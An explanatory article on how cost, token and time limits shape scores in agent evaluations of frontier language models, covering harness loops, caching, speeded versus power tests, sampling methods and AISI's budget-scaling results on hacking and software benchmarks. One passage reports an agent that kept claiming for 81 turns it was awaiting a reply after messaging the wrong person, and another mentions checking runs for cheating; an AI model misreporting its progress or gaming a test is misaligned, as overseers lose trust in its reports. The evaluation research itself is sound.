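# How cost and time limits shape what tests of frontier language models measure

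## How a long test run works, what it costs and how it is stopped

An agent evaluation is a test in which a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, carries out a task on a computer by itself. The model might fix a bug in a large program, break into a practice network or solve a research-level mathematics problem. It works in a loop, using a tool, reading the result and deciding what to do next. Evaluators call a model working this way an agent. A run is one attempt at one task, and a benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule.

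A single run can take hours and use tens of millions of tokens, the units of text that models read and write and that companies bill for. A token is about three quarters of an English word, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*. Some agents continue with a hopeless task indefinitely, so the evaluator has to set a budget, which is the most an agent may use on a run, in tokens, steps, money or clock time. The budget affects the score, and evaluators disagree about how to choose it. Some would give every model the same modest budget. Others would keep raising the budget until the increases no longer help, or publish the cost beside the score, or give people and models equal budgets. Choosing between these approaches requires some knowledge of what happens during a run and why long runs are so expensive.

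### The agent loop

The software around the model, which evaluators call the harness, gives it tools, manages its memory and enforces the limits. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. With a grader added at the end, a test run goes like this:

1. The harness assembles a prompt, which holds general instructions, a description of each tool and the task.
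2. The model reads the prompt and replies. The reply either asks for a tool ("list the files in this folder") or is a closing message.
3. If the model asked for a tool, the harness runs it and adds both the request and the result to the end of the prompt.
4. The model reads the whole prompt again, now longer, and replies again. This can happen hundreds of times.
5. The model writes a message with no tool request in it. The harness takes this as the end of the run.
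6. A grader checks the work.

For software tasks, the grader is usually another program that checks the state of the files, so the agent's closing message hardly matters. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran up to 12 frontier models on seven benchmarks, mostly with graders of this kind. Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, comes with tests that the finished work must pass. In the hacking exercises, the agent has to find a hidden piece of text called the "flag". They needed a second language model as judge only for written answers to medical and exam questions.

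### Why cost grows faster than length

Step 4 is the expensive part. The model retains nothing between replies, so the harness resends the entire history each time, and the company that runs the model charges for processing it.

Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens, some of them the model's own writing and most of them output from tools. The model reads 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second and 2,000 × *n* at step *n*. The total after *n* steps is

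2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + *n*) = 1,000 × *n* × (*n* + 1).

A run of 100 steps therefore reads 10.1 million tokens, and a run of 200 steps reads 40.2 million, about four times as many. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) reports the same quadratic growth in working coding agents, including Codex.

Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the company's most capable generally available model at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. At that rate, reading costs $80.80 for a run of 100 steps and $321.60 for 200. If the model writes 500 of the 2,000 tokens in each step, writing adds only $2 and $4, respectively.

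Few people pay those sums, because of prompt caching. When a new prompt begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one, the company can reuse its earlier computation, and it charges much less for the repeated text. On Fable 5.2, Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens to read stored text, a fortieth of the normal $8. Storing the text costs $10 per million tokens, a quarter more than reading it normally.

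| | 100 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens read | 10.1 million | 40.2 million |
| Reading, without caching | $80.80 | $321.60 |
| Storing each new piece of text once | $2.00 | $4.00 |
| Re-reading stored text | $1.98 | $7.96 |
| Reading, with caching | $3.98 | $11.96 |

Caching removes about 95% of the bill here. Bolin writes that with cache hits the work of running the model grows linearly with the conversation instead of quadratically. The bill still grows somewhat faster than linearly, because the re-reading row quadruples, though from a low base, and overtakes the cost of storing just past step 100. The bill also depends heavily on the discount for stored text. *Silent and Costly* (2026) gives a tenth of the normal price as the typical rate, at which the two runs would cost about $10 and $36.

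Savings from caching vary. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) followed the use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on a real software project. The model read 15.31 billion tokens and wrote 20.2 million, about 760 read for every one written. The cache supplied 99.3% of the tokens read, which cut the cost by 88.6%. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) tested four models from three companies on long tasks and found savings of 41% to 80%. The discount is easy to lose because the match has to be exact. Bolin recalls a bug in which Codex listed some of its tools in an inconsistent order, and each change meant the stored history could not be reused. Anthropic's standard cache expires after five minutes, so an agent that waits ten minutes for a program to finish may lose the discount on its whole history. Two evaluators can therefore run the same model for the same number of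 tokens and get quite different bills.

A model's context window, the most text it can handle in one call, also limits how long the history can get. For recent Claude models, the window is a million tokens. Before a run reaches the limit, the harness usually replaces the history with a summary, a step called compaction. McFadyen and colleagues set their harness to do this at 130,000 tokens, which the example above would pass after 65 steps. Compaction makes very long runs possible and restarts the growth in cost from a lower level, but the agent loses whatever the summary leaves out.

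### What ends a run

In the simplest case, the model ends the run when it judges the task finished or gives up, but evaluators cannot rely on this. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague where to find some code. It sent the question to the wrong person, then reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing done.

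For such cases the harness needs limits. UK AISI's *Setting Limits*, part of the manual for Inspect, the testing software of Britain's AI Security Institute, covers most of the kinds in use:

- A token limit can count everything the model reads and writes, only what it writes, or a weighted mix.
- A step limit counts the model's replies. (Inspect calls these turns. It can also count messages, which include the results that tools send back.)
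- A dollar limit multiplies each type of token by its price, so the evaluator has to supply a price list.
- A clock limit counts either all the time that passes or only working time, which leaves out waiting for a busy server.

These limits are less interchangeable than they look. In the example above, a limit of 10 million tokens on everything read stops the agent after 99 steps. Doubling the limit to 20 million allows only 41 more, because the agent reads more tokens at each later step.

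Some harnesses also check for agents that repeat themselves. McFadyen and colleagues stopped a run when a second model judged three answers in a row to be essentially the same.

Published budgets differ by up to about a thousandfold between benchmarks. McFadyen and colleagues converted the usual limits into tokens and got 16,000 for HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and 1 million for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. For SWE-Bench Pro, a set of repairs to real software, the limits run up to about 16 million tokens, the equivalent of 250 steps. Much of this variation reflects custom as well as the needs of the tasks.

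When a run hits its limit, Inspect grades whatever the agent has produced so far. According to UK AISI, the grade is nearly always "incorrect". This is the underlying problem with budgets, because an agent stopped one step from the answer gets the same zero as one that tried everything and failed, and the published score does not distinguish between them.

How much this matters depends on the benchmark. In one arm of their experiment, McFadyen and colleagues told the agent whether each answer was right and stopped it at the first correct one. On Terminal-Bench, with a limit of 10 million tokens, 65.8% of runs succeeded, 21.0% ended in repetition and 13.2% ran out of tokens. Without a token limit, the score would therefore have been between 65.8% and 79.0%, depending on how many of the runs that ran out of tokens would have succeeded. On SWE-Bench Pro, with a limit of 30 million tokens, only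 0.3% of runs ran out, so the uncertainty there is negligible.

### The score curve and the time horizon

One way round the problem is to report the score at every budget up to the largest one tested. If the harness records how many tokens each run had used when it first reached a correct answer, the score curve is

*S*(*t*) = (number of runs solved by token count *t*) ÷ (number of all runs).

If three of five runs succeed, after 0.4, 1.2 and 3 million tokens, then *S* is 20% at 1 million tokens, 40% at 2 million and 60% at 5 million. An ordinary benchmark score is one point on the curve of *S* against token budget. The curve can never fall, but it can plateau. In practice, the gain from a larger budget varies a lot between benchmarks.

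The method has two weaknesses. It assumes that an agent with a budget of 1 million tokens would behave as it does in the first million tokens of a longer run, which is reasonable if the agent is not told its budget and doubtful if it is. It also gives credit for any correct answer during the run, even if the agent later replaced it. McFadyen and colleagues checked this by scoring only the first or only the last answer in the arm without feedback. Scores fell on most benchmarks, most sharply on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse.

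A different summary, and the best-known one, is the time horizon. It comes from METR, an independent evaluator of AI agents, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR first establishes how long each task takes a skilled person, mostly by paying people to do it. It then has the agent attempt each task six times and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

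chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*d* ÷ *h*)^*b*),

where *d* is the time the task takes a person, *b* sets how steeply success falls off, and *h* is the 50% time horizon. On a task with *d* equal to *h* the formula gives exactly one half. For GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, *h* came to about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

GPT-5's time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes measures task difficulty in hours of human work. It is often misread as the time GPT-5 spent working. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A long run can be a bad sign, because repeated failures can stretch a job of twenty operations to eighty, as Wang and colleagues point out.

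Token and time limits affect the time horizon METR calculates, even though the formula doesn't include them. If an agent reaches either limit without a solution, the run counts as a failure and lowers the fitted curve. After the runs, METR checks whether the model had enough tokens.

### Speeded tests and power tests

Psychologists studied a version of this problem long before anyone tested a language model. Gulliksen's *Theory of Mental Tests* (1950) distinguishes two ideal types of test. In a pure speed test, the questions are easy enough for anyone to answer, but the time limit is too short for anyone to finish, so the score is the number of questions completed. A pure power test has no time limit and its questions range from easy to very hard, so the score measures what a person can do given ample time. Nearly all real exams combine elements of both types.

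For some decades, many psychologists thought it harmless that timed tests mix speed with knowledge. In 1923, Ruch and Koerth gave 122 people the US Army's Alpha test. The test-takers wrote in black pencil for the standard time, in blue for the same time again, and then in red for as long as they liked. Scores at the standard time correlated at 0.945 with the final, untimed scores, so the time limit seemed to barely change how people ranked. Daniel Jurich describes the study, and an objection Davidson and Carroll raised in 1945, in a chapter of Margolis and Feinberg's *Integrating Timing Considerations to Improve Testing Practices* (2020). They objected that the two scores were bound to agree because the untimed score included everything written in black. When Davidson and Carroll measured speed and knowledge separately, they found that these were distinct abilities and that timed scores blended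 them.

The same objection applies to agents. The score at 10 million tokens includes every run already solved at 1 million, so similar model rankings at two points on the same score curves are weaker evidence than they seem that the budget doesn't matter.

A time limit can lower scores without changing how test-takers rank. *Time-Limit Tests* (Cronbach and Warrington, 1951) counts a test as completely unspeeded if extra time would change nobody's standing relative to the others, even if everyone's score would rise. That definition suits a buyer who wants the better of two models, but it is no use to a safety institute that needs to know whether a model can break into a network at all.

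A cruder measure, which Stafford proposed in 1971, is the share of all errors that come from questions a person never reached. A close equivalent for agents, which is easy to calculate, is the share of failed runs that the limit cut off. Based on McFadyen and colleagues' figures for the arm with feedback, that share is about 39% on Terminal-Bench and 1% on SWE-Bench Pro. The Terminal-Bench test was noticeably speeded even at 10 million tokens, and the SWE-Bench Pro test was close to a pure power test. The measure works badly for people because they start to guess when they see time running out. *Methods for Measuring Speededness* (Cintron, 2021) lists random guessing and rushing, along with blank answers, as signs of a tight limit. An agent that doesn't know its budget has no reason to guess or rush, so counting cut-off runs probably works better for agents than counting blanks does for students.

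Short time limits save money on exam rooms and invigilators, and a common limit makes results easier to compare. Lord's *Speeded Tests and Power Tests* (1953) compared how well different tests predicted the course grades of 649 new students. Speeded tests were the better predictors in short sittings, and power tests in long ones.

People usually take tests under time pressure. Exams have time limits, and METR asks the people who do its tasks to finish as quickly as they can. Models usually have a token limit instead, which doesn't account for speed. Anthropic sells a fast mode for Fable 5.2 that runs up to two and a half times as quickly at double the price, but the same token limit would apply in either mode. McFadyen and colleagues limited each model reply to 90 minutes, but they reran any run that hit the limit. Some tests do limit models by time. Terminal-Bench has published limits in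 hours, and RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, gives agents fixed time budgets of up to eight hours.

McFadyen and colleagues liken a test with one small budget and one chance to answer to examining a human expert under severe time pressure. The comparison is fair for the result, but not for how the work is done. A person under pressure skips the hard parts and cuts corners in order to hand in something. An agent that has not been told its budget works at its usual pace until the harness stops it, and the grader then marks the half-finished files.

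## The case for one modest limit for every model

Most benchmarks give every model the same budget, usually a fairly small one. This is partly habit, but there are also good reasons for it. People outside the large AI companies can afford to run a cheap test and to repeat it. A low limit can also keep strong models from all scoring near 100%, and it stops weak models from reaching that score by trying everything.

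### What a test costs

The EvalEval Coalition, which promotes the sharing of evaluation results, collected published costs in *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). The most expensive pass through GAIA, a set of questions that call for web searches and reasoning, cost $2,829. (A pass is one attempt at every task in the benchmark.)

The $2,829 figure is the top of a wide range. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, gives a median of $140 for GAIA and notes that the higher figure doesn't include savings from caching. With the 41% to 80% savings that *Don't Break the Cache* found on long tasks, the same pass would cost about $570 to $1,670.

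PaperBench costs more. The agent has to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers, writing all the code itself. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues estimated in *PaperBench* (2025) that a 12-hour run of o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, costs $400 per paper, and that using a second model to grade the work adds $66 per paper. The total for all 20 papers is $9,320. The coalition's slightly higher figure of about $9,500 is reasonable because each run also needs a rented graphics processor.

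These prices cover a single pass, and an agent may solve a task on one pass and fail it on another. Eight passes through PaperBench would cost about $76,000 for one agent. According to the coalition, eight passes would raise the cost of *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of nine models on nine benchmarks, from $40,000 to about $320,000. Prices per token have since fallen. Anthropic charged $15 per million tokens read for Claude Opus 4.1 in September 2025 and charges $8 for Fable 5.2. But token budgets have grown, and some tests now allow 100 million tokens per run.

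### What the savings can buy

Suppose an evaluator has $1,000 and a model that solves about half the tasks. If the runs are independent, the 95% margin of error on the score is about

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ *n*),

where *n* is the number of runs. At $5 per run, the money pays for 200 runs and a margin of 6.9 percentage points. A limit that brings the price down to $1.25 pays for 800 runs and halves the margin to 3.5 points.

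Repeated runs also show how consistent a model is. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested 14 models on 47 simulated cases in which the agent has to get care for a patient by dealing with insurers, clinics and suppliers. Running every case three times cost between $28 and $770 per model. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 tied for first place, each completing 52.5% of runs without breaking a rule. But Grok succeeded all three times on 38.3% of the cases, and Claude on only 27.7%. Anyone choosing an agent for real patients would want to know about this difference, which can't be seen by running each case once. Even with three runs per case, the best model was not significantly better than the next five.

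More runs of the same kind are not always the best use of the money. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 30,859 runs on 22 benchmarks. They define the reliability of a ranking of models as

*R* = *M* ÷ (*M* + *T*/*n* + *H*/*k* + *E*/(*nk*)),

where *n* is the number of tasks and *k* the number of harnesses. *M* is the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between models, *T* the part that comes from models suiting particular tasks, *H* the part that comes from models suiting particular harnesses, and *E* the remaining noise. Adding tasks does nothing about *H*/*k*. On the benchmarks they studied, even an infinite number of extra tasks would raise *R* by less than 0.1.

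Adding benchmarks helped much more. By their projections, spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a general ranking from 0.44 to 0.75. An evaluator who saves money with a low limit should therefore probably spend the savings on other benchmarks and harnesses.

### Keeping strong models apart

UK AISI sets a low limit for a different reason. In one series of hacking tests, it stops agents at 2.5 million tokens per task, although it allows up to 100 million in its larger exercises. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that without the cap, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

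METR's formula can pin down a model's time horizon only if the model fails some tasks. Suppose a model solves every task in AISI's series, the longest of which takes an expert 12 hours, and take *b* = 1 for simplicity. A horizon of 100 hours predicts an 89% chance of success on the 12-hour task, and a horizon of 1,000 hours predicts 99%. The longer horizon fits the perfect record better, and extending it further always improves the fit, so there is no best estimate.

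The same problem affects rankings. In the standard statistical model of test questions, the information a task gives about a language model's ability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the language model solves it. This is 0.25 at a success rate of 50% and about 0.01 at 99%. A cap that lowers the success rate from 99% to 70% makes each run about 20 times as informative.

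However, the cap slightly changes which ability the test measures, because it turns a power test into a partly speeded one. AISI acknowledges that the cap understates what models can do, but using the same cap lets it compare results over time.

The cap is also becoming less useful as models improve. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six. The obvious remedy is harder tasks, which AISI is developing. That takes longer than setting a cap, because someone has to write the tasks and pay experts to do them. AISI has only a few human completion times even for the six longest tasks it already uses.

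### Stopping brute force

If an agent can check its own guesses, a large budget rewards persistence. An agent whose guesses are each right 1% of the time, independently, has a chance of

1 − 0.99^*k*

of finding the answer in *k* guesses. This is 10% after 10 guesses, 78% after 150 and over 99.9% after 1,000. With a big enough budget, a poor guesser and an expert get the same score.

Vasudevan and colleagues limited each agent to 150 actions per case because, without a limit, an agent could ask everyone about everything. A typical case has seven parties who between them know 31 relevant facts. The agent can see how many actions it has left.

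The 150-action limit usually didn't decide the result. Of 1,053 runs that failed to reach all the required outcomes, 219 ran out of actions, and 744 ended because the agent stopped with work still to do. But the limit affected some models far more than others. Inkling used all 150 actions in 54% of its runs and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 in 33%, while none of Gemini 3.7 Flash's 87 incomplete runs reached the limit. The counts don't show whether Inkling was guessing or working in small steps. If it was working in small steps, the common limit penalised its style of work, and Vasudevan and colleagues accept that a larger budget might help the models that ran out.

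I would expect their grading rules to do more against brute force than the limit does, since one prohibited action fails the whole run.

 In hacking tests the whole idea is doubtful, because trying thousands of passwords is a real method of attack.

### Running fewer tasks

Instead of shortening each run, evaluators can run fewer tasks. This works extremely well for static tests, in which a model answers each question once and uses no tools. Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, studied HELM, a large set of language tests from Stanford that could cost more than $10,000 per model. Their shortened version, Flash-HELM, works from coarse to fine:

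1. Test the new model on a sample of 20 examples and rank it against the models already on the list.
2. If the rank is so low that sampling error can't explain it, stop and report a rough position.
3. Otherwise repeat with 50 examples, then 200, then 1,000, then the full set.

Only models near the top get the full test. On seven models that Perlitz and colleagues had not used in designing the method, it produced ranks close to those from the full test, with savings of up to 200-fold. The coalition says savings are usually 100- to 200-fold. The order at the top remained uncertain, because neighbouring models often swapped places even when the test included every example.

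Agent benchmarks have much less to cut. HELM has 65,000 examples, while an agent benchmark may have 50 tasks, each requiring a long run. Results also depend on the harness, so a subset that works for one harness may mislead for another. Ndzomga tried keeping only the tasks with a solve rate *p* between 30% and 70% among earlier agents, where *p*(1 − *p*) is high. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, reducing their number by a factor of about 1.8 to 3.3. The rank correlation between agents' scores on the subset and on the full benchmark averaged 0.94 and was 0.87 in the worst case.

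The method needs five to ten agents to take the full test first, and a sudden jump in ability can make the chosen tasks useless. It also failed on SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, where only four of 65 tasks fell in the middle range. More seriously for safety work, it throws out the hardest tasks. A new and possibly dangerous ability would first appear on those tasks, even though they add little to a ranking when every agent fails them.

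Making each task easier to run has its own risks. Starace and colleagues offer a cheaper version of PaperBench that grades the agent's code without executing it. This cuts the cost of running the agent to about $4,000 and the cost of grading to $10 per paper. For o1, scores on the two versions correlated at only 0.48.

### Stopping when the answer is clear

Evaluators can also save money and time by stopping a test once the result is precise enough. But checking the results repeatedly raises the chance of a false finding. If two models are equally good and an evaluator checks five times at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of declaring a winner at some point is about 14%.

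Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, borrow a method from clinical trials that uses a stricter significance threshold each time the evaluator checks the results, so that the total chance of a false finding stays at 5%. With five checks, the threshold is about 1.6%. The evaluator can stop when one model is clearly ahead, when a meaningful difference has become unlikely, or when the margin of error is small enough. On published results for 206 models that interpret images, accepting a margin of 2.5 points cut the cost by 80%.

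*AV-AIVAT* (2026) goes further and uses a margin of error that holds at all times simultaneously, so the evaluator can check the results after every trial. It reports a 74-fold saving for agents playing games with hidden information, where the evaluator can deal as many independent hands as needed.

Most agent benchmarks are too small for savings like these. With 50 tasks and a score near 50%, running each task once gives a margin of error of about 14 points. Reducing that to 2.5 points would take over 1,500 independent runs. Ndzomga reports a median cost of $3.26 per task for a 50-task set of software repairs, and at that price the runs would cost about $5,000. The evaluator therefore usually runs out of tasks or money long before a stopping rule applies.

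In *How Efficient Is Your Agent?*, Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026) set a separate step limit for each task. Before each task, their method predicts a number of steps within which the agent will probably succeed. The budget is too small to check every prediction, so the method selects tasks at random, runs those up to the predicted number and skips the rest. If a task had a one in four chance of selection, an error found there counts four times, to make up for errors on the tasks skipped. A cut-off run counts as "not solved yet" instead of as a failure. The method estimates how long success takes, not a benchmark score, but it shows that an evaluator can hold average spending down without giving every task the same limit.

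### Evaluators' deadlines

Evaluators are short of time as well as money. METR warns that its capacity is limited and it may skip some releases. One time-horizon measurement takes about 1,000 runs, which should finish in a day. But equipment breaks, tasks need fixing, and people have to check suspicious runs for cheating, so the process takes at least one to two weeks.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists nine model evaluation reports from 2025 and only two from 2026, on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. METR also carried out broader risk assessments in 2026, so a lack of capacity doesn't fully explain the drop. METR accepts no payment for this work, but AI companies have given it access and tokens. Its staff time may well be scarcer than its tokens, and a lower token limit would do little to free up staff time.

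Tests before a release have the tightest deadlines. miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the access periods that companies and evaluators have disclosed:

| Model | Evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |

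Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most such evaluations. The list is only a rough guide, because miclchen compiled it with an AI model and spot-checked the entries, and many companies disclose nothing. But it fits an earlier press report. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), eight people told the Financial Times that OpenAI had recently given its testers just days.

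A short deadline is a weaker argument for a low token limit than it seems, because runs can go in parallel. Kapoor and colleagues used hundreds of virtual machines to cut evaluations from weeks to hours. But each run still takes as long as the agent needs, and companies limit how many requests a customer may send. Starace and colleagues had to leave out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because of Anthropic's request limits, and they chose their 12-hour limit "for practical reasons". An evaluator who has three days of access and allows 12 hours per run has time to fix a broken harness and start again. At 36 hours per run, there is hardly time for a second attempt.

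### Right order, low scores

The main objection to a low limit is that it may rank the models correctly while understating what all of them can do. Extra runs don't fix this, because they reduce the random error in the score at 2.5 million tokens but don't measure the score at 100 million.

The best reply is Ndzomga's point that most people use leaderboards only to choose between models. Absolute scores are unreliable anyway, since benchmark tasks are not a representative sample of real work, graders make mistakes and the harness affects the result. If a cheap test distorts every model's score in the same regular way, their ranking stays the same. In Ndzomga's experiments with fewer tasks, the best methods for selecting tasks kept rank correlations of at least 0.90 under every check, while the share of variation in full scores that they could predict fell from 90% to as little as 54%.

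Ndzomga cut the number of tasks but gave every agent its usual budget on the rest. Cutting the budget affects some models more than others. AISI found that recent models benefit disproportionately from more tokens, so a low cap shrinks their lead over older models and could in principle reverse the order. Whether a low limit is defensible therefore depends on how similarly the models' scores rise with budget, which task-reduction experiments don't measure.

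Ndzomga also advises against using the reduced test for absolute claims about what a model can do. Flash-HELM suggests a compromise for such cases, which is to screen every model with a low limit and then test the few whose results matter most with a much higher one. This would keep most of the savings but give up the single limit. It could also miss a model that looks harmless at 2.5 million tokens but becomes dangerous at 100 million.

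## The case for letting models run as long as extra spending helps

A criminal group whose agent hasn't broken into a network after 2.5 million tokens can pay for more. A safety institute therefore needs to know what a model can do with ample resources, even if tests with a small budget would rank models correctly. AISI's *More compute, more capability* is the fullest statement of this view. AISI treats a model's ability as a curve that varies with budget, and a score still rising at the budget limit as only a lower bound. It now tests models at several budgets and uses very large ones for the hardest tasks.

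The choice of token limit could affect safety decisions. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens but might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million, which could take it past a threshold for dangerous ability. Readers often can't check whether a low limit affected a published result, because many sources don't report their limits. Of 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues examined, 42 did not report a token limit and 47 did not report a time limit.

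### What happened when the budgets went up

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, provide the best evidence. Their main experiment covered three models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model attempted every task in five benchmarks ten times, for nearly 24,000 runs in all. The benchmarks were Terminal-Bench, SWE-Bench Pro, FrontierMath, HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many academic fields. The researchers removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam because a persistent agent could guess the answers.

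Each run had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens, and the agent could submit up to 999 answers. After each submission, it received a standard prompt to check its approach, then refine the answer or try something different. In half the runs, the agent also received feedback on whether the answer was correct, and the run ended at the first correct one. (On HealthBench, the feedback was the number of points the answer had earned.) In the other half, it received only confirmation that its answer was saved.

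The table shows the average gain over the usual published budget or, where published budgets vary, over the top of their range. The ± figures show the spread across models. The last column divides the gain by the number of tenfold increases in budget, because some budgets grew far more than others.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget | Tested budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
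| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 86 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

HealthBench is the clearest case of a budget that was already big enough. Multiplying it by 625 made almost no difference.

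The FrontierMath gain of 11.7 points is weak evidence because it amounts to only about 1.4 of the 12 tasks. McFadyen and colleagues also warn that the newer models may have trained on these problems, which are public.

The Terminal-Bench gain in the table is much smaller than the gain in AISI's own summary because the two are measured from different starting points. AISI reports that a tenfold increase, from 1 million to 10 million tokens, raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. The table shows gains of 1.3 points and 0.3 points. The 1.3 points cover only the 37% increase from 7.3 million to 10 million tokens, and most of the runs that would succeed had already done so by 7.3 million.

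Terminal-Bench's usual budget may also be lower than 7.3 million tokens. The benchmark sets a time limit for each task, from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours, and an agent uses roughly 7.3 million tokens in 3.3 hours. But half the tasks allow 15 minutes or less, in which an agent uses much closer to 1 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues conclude that scores on the software benchmarks have little room to improve beyond the usual budgets. That seems right for SWE-Bench Pro but is misleading for Terminal-Bench, where the score was still rising by about 9 points per tenfold increase in the token budget.

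### Which curves flattened

To decide whether a curve had reached a plateau, McFadyen and colleagues calculated its slope over the last doubling of the budget:

*g* = (*S*(limit) − *S*(limit ÷ 2)) ÷ log₁₀ 2,

where *S* is the score in percentage points. They count growth as weak if *g* is below 1 point per tenfold increase. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, a curve counts as flat if the last doubling added less than 0.3 points.

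By this test, all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, all six leveled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models leveled off early, and the later ones mostly kept improving. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, five of the six leveled off between 64,000 and 5 million tokens. Results on SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern.

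The test is sensitive. Each model made 430 runs on Terminal-Bench with feedback and 430 without, so two late successes out of 430 are enough for a curve to count as still rising. On FrontierMath, with 60 runs, one late success is enough.

A flat curve is ambiguous too, because it may reflect the limits of the harness rather than those of the model. On SWE-Bench Pro without feedback, 92% of runs ended because the agent kept giving the same answer, and 8% used up their 30 million tokens. The curve holds each finished run at its final score, so it would flatten once most runs had ended, even if a better harness could have helped the agent make further progress. McFadyen and colleagues accept this and describe their plateaus as properties of their set-up. Their single, simple harness gives a conservative estimate of what extra tokens can do.

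### Why newer models gain more

A newer model can improve on an older one by solving tasks the older one couldn't (reach), solving the same tasks more consistently (reliability), or solving them with fewer tokens (efficiency). McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach if the model solves it in at least two runs, which rules out a single lucky success. They estimate how reach, reliability and efficiency change with release date. The table gives the estimated change from the oldest model tested to the newest, for a task of average difficulty.

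| Benchmark | Reach (points) | Reliability (points) | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 | +61 | no clear change |
| Hacking exercises | +49 | +22 | −75% |
| Terminal-Bench | +25 | +15 | −33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | +22 | no clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 | no clear change | −49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | +10 | −19% |

A small budget hides much of a new model's progress. On FrontierMath, Terminal-Bench and the hacking exercises, newer models' gains in reach were largest on the hardest tasks, which tend to need the most tokens. A small budget shows gains in efficiency well enough, because a more efficient model solves more tasks before the budget runs out.

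A low limit may still be adequate for evaluators who only want to rank models. On all six benchmarks, newer models tended to reach a 5% success rate with fewer tokens than older ones, so they were often ahead at small budgets too. However, AISI reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

### Budgets in the tens of millions and beyond

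The hacking results come from separate AISI tests, in which the agent always knew whether it had succeeded. In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular reported that recent models could benefit from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after using between 10 million and 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. AISI said that before November 2025, extra budget had rarely changed results because models lost track of what they were doing or failed to recover from mistakes.

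With a limit of 50 million tokens, these runs cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. At that average, running each of 71 tasks five times would cost about $3,550.

AISI also has a much longer exercise called The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Of the five models in McFadyen and colleagues' analysis, two had plateaued by the 100-million-token limit, probably for opposite reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, was stuck, while Claude Mythos Preview, the newest, had completed most of the steps. An evaluator who looked only for a plateau would treat the two cases alike.

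High spending by itself doesn't indicate skill. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on one set of hacking exercises rose with budget. But on a defensive benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 got the best score with about a tenth as many tokens as the DeepSeek runs. This comparison is between different models, so Opus might have scored even higher with more tokens.

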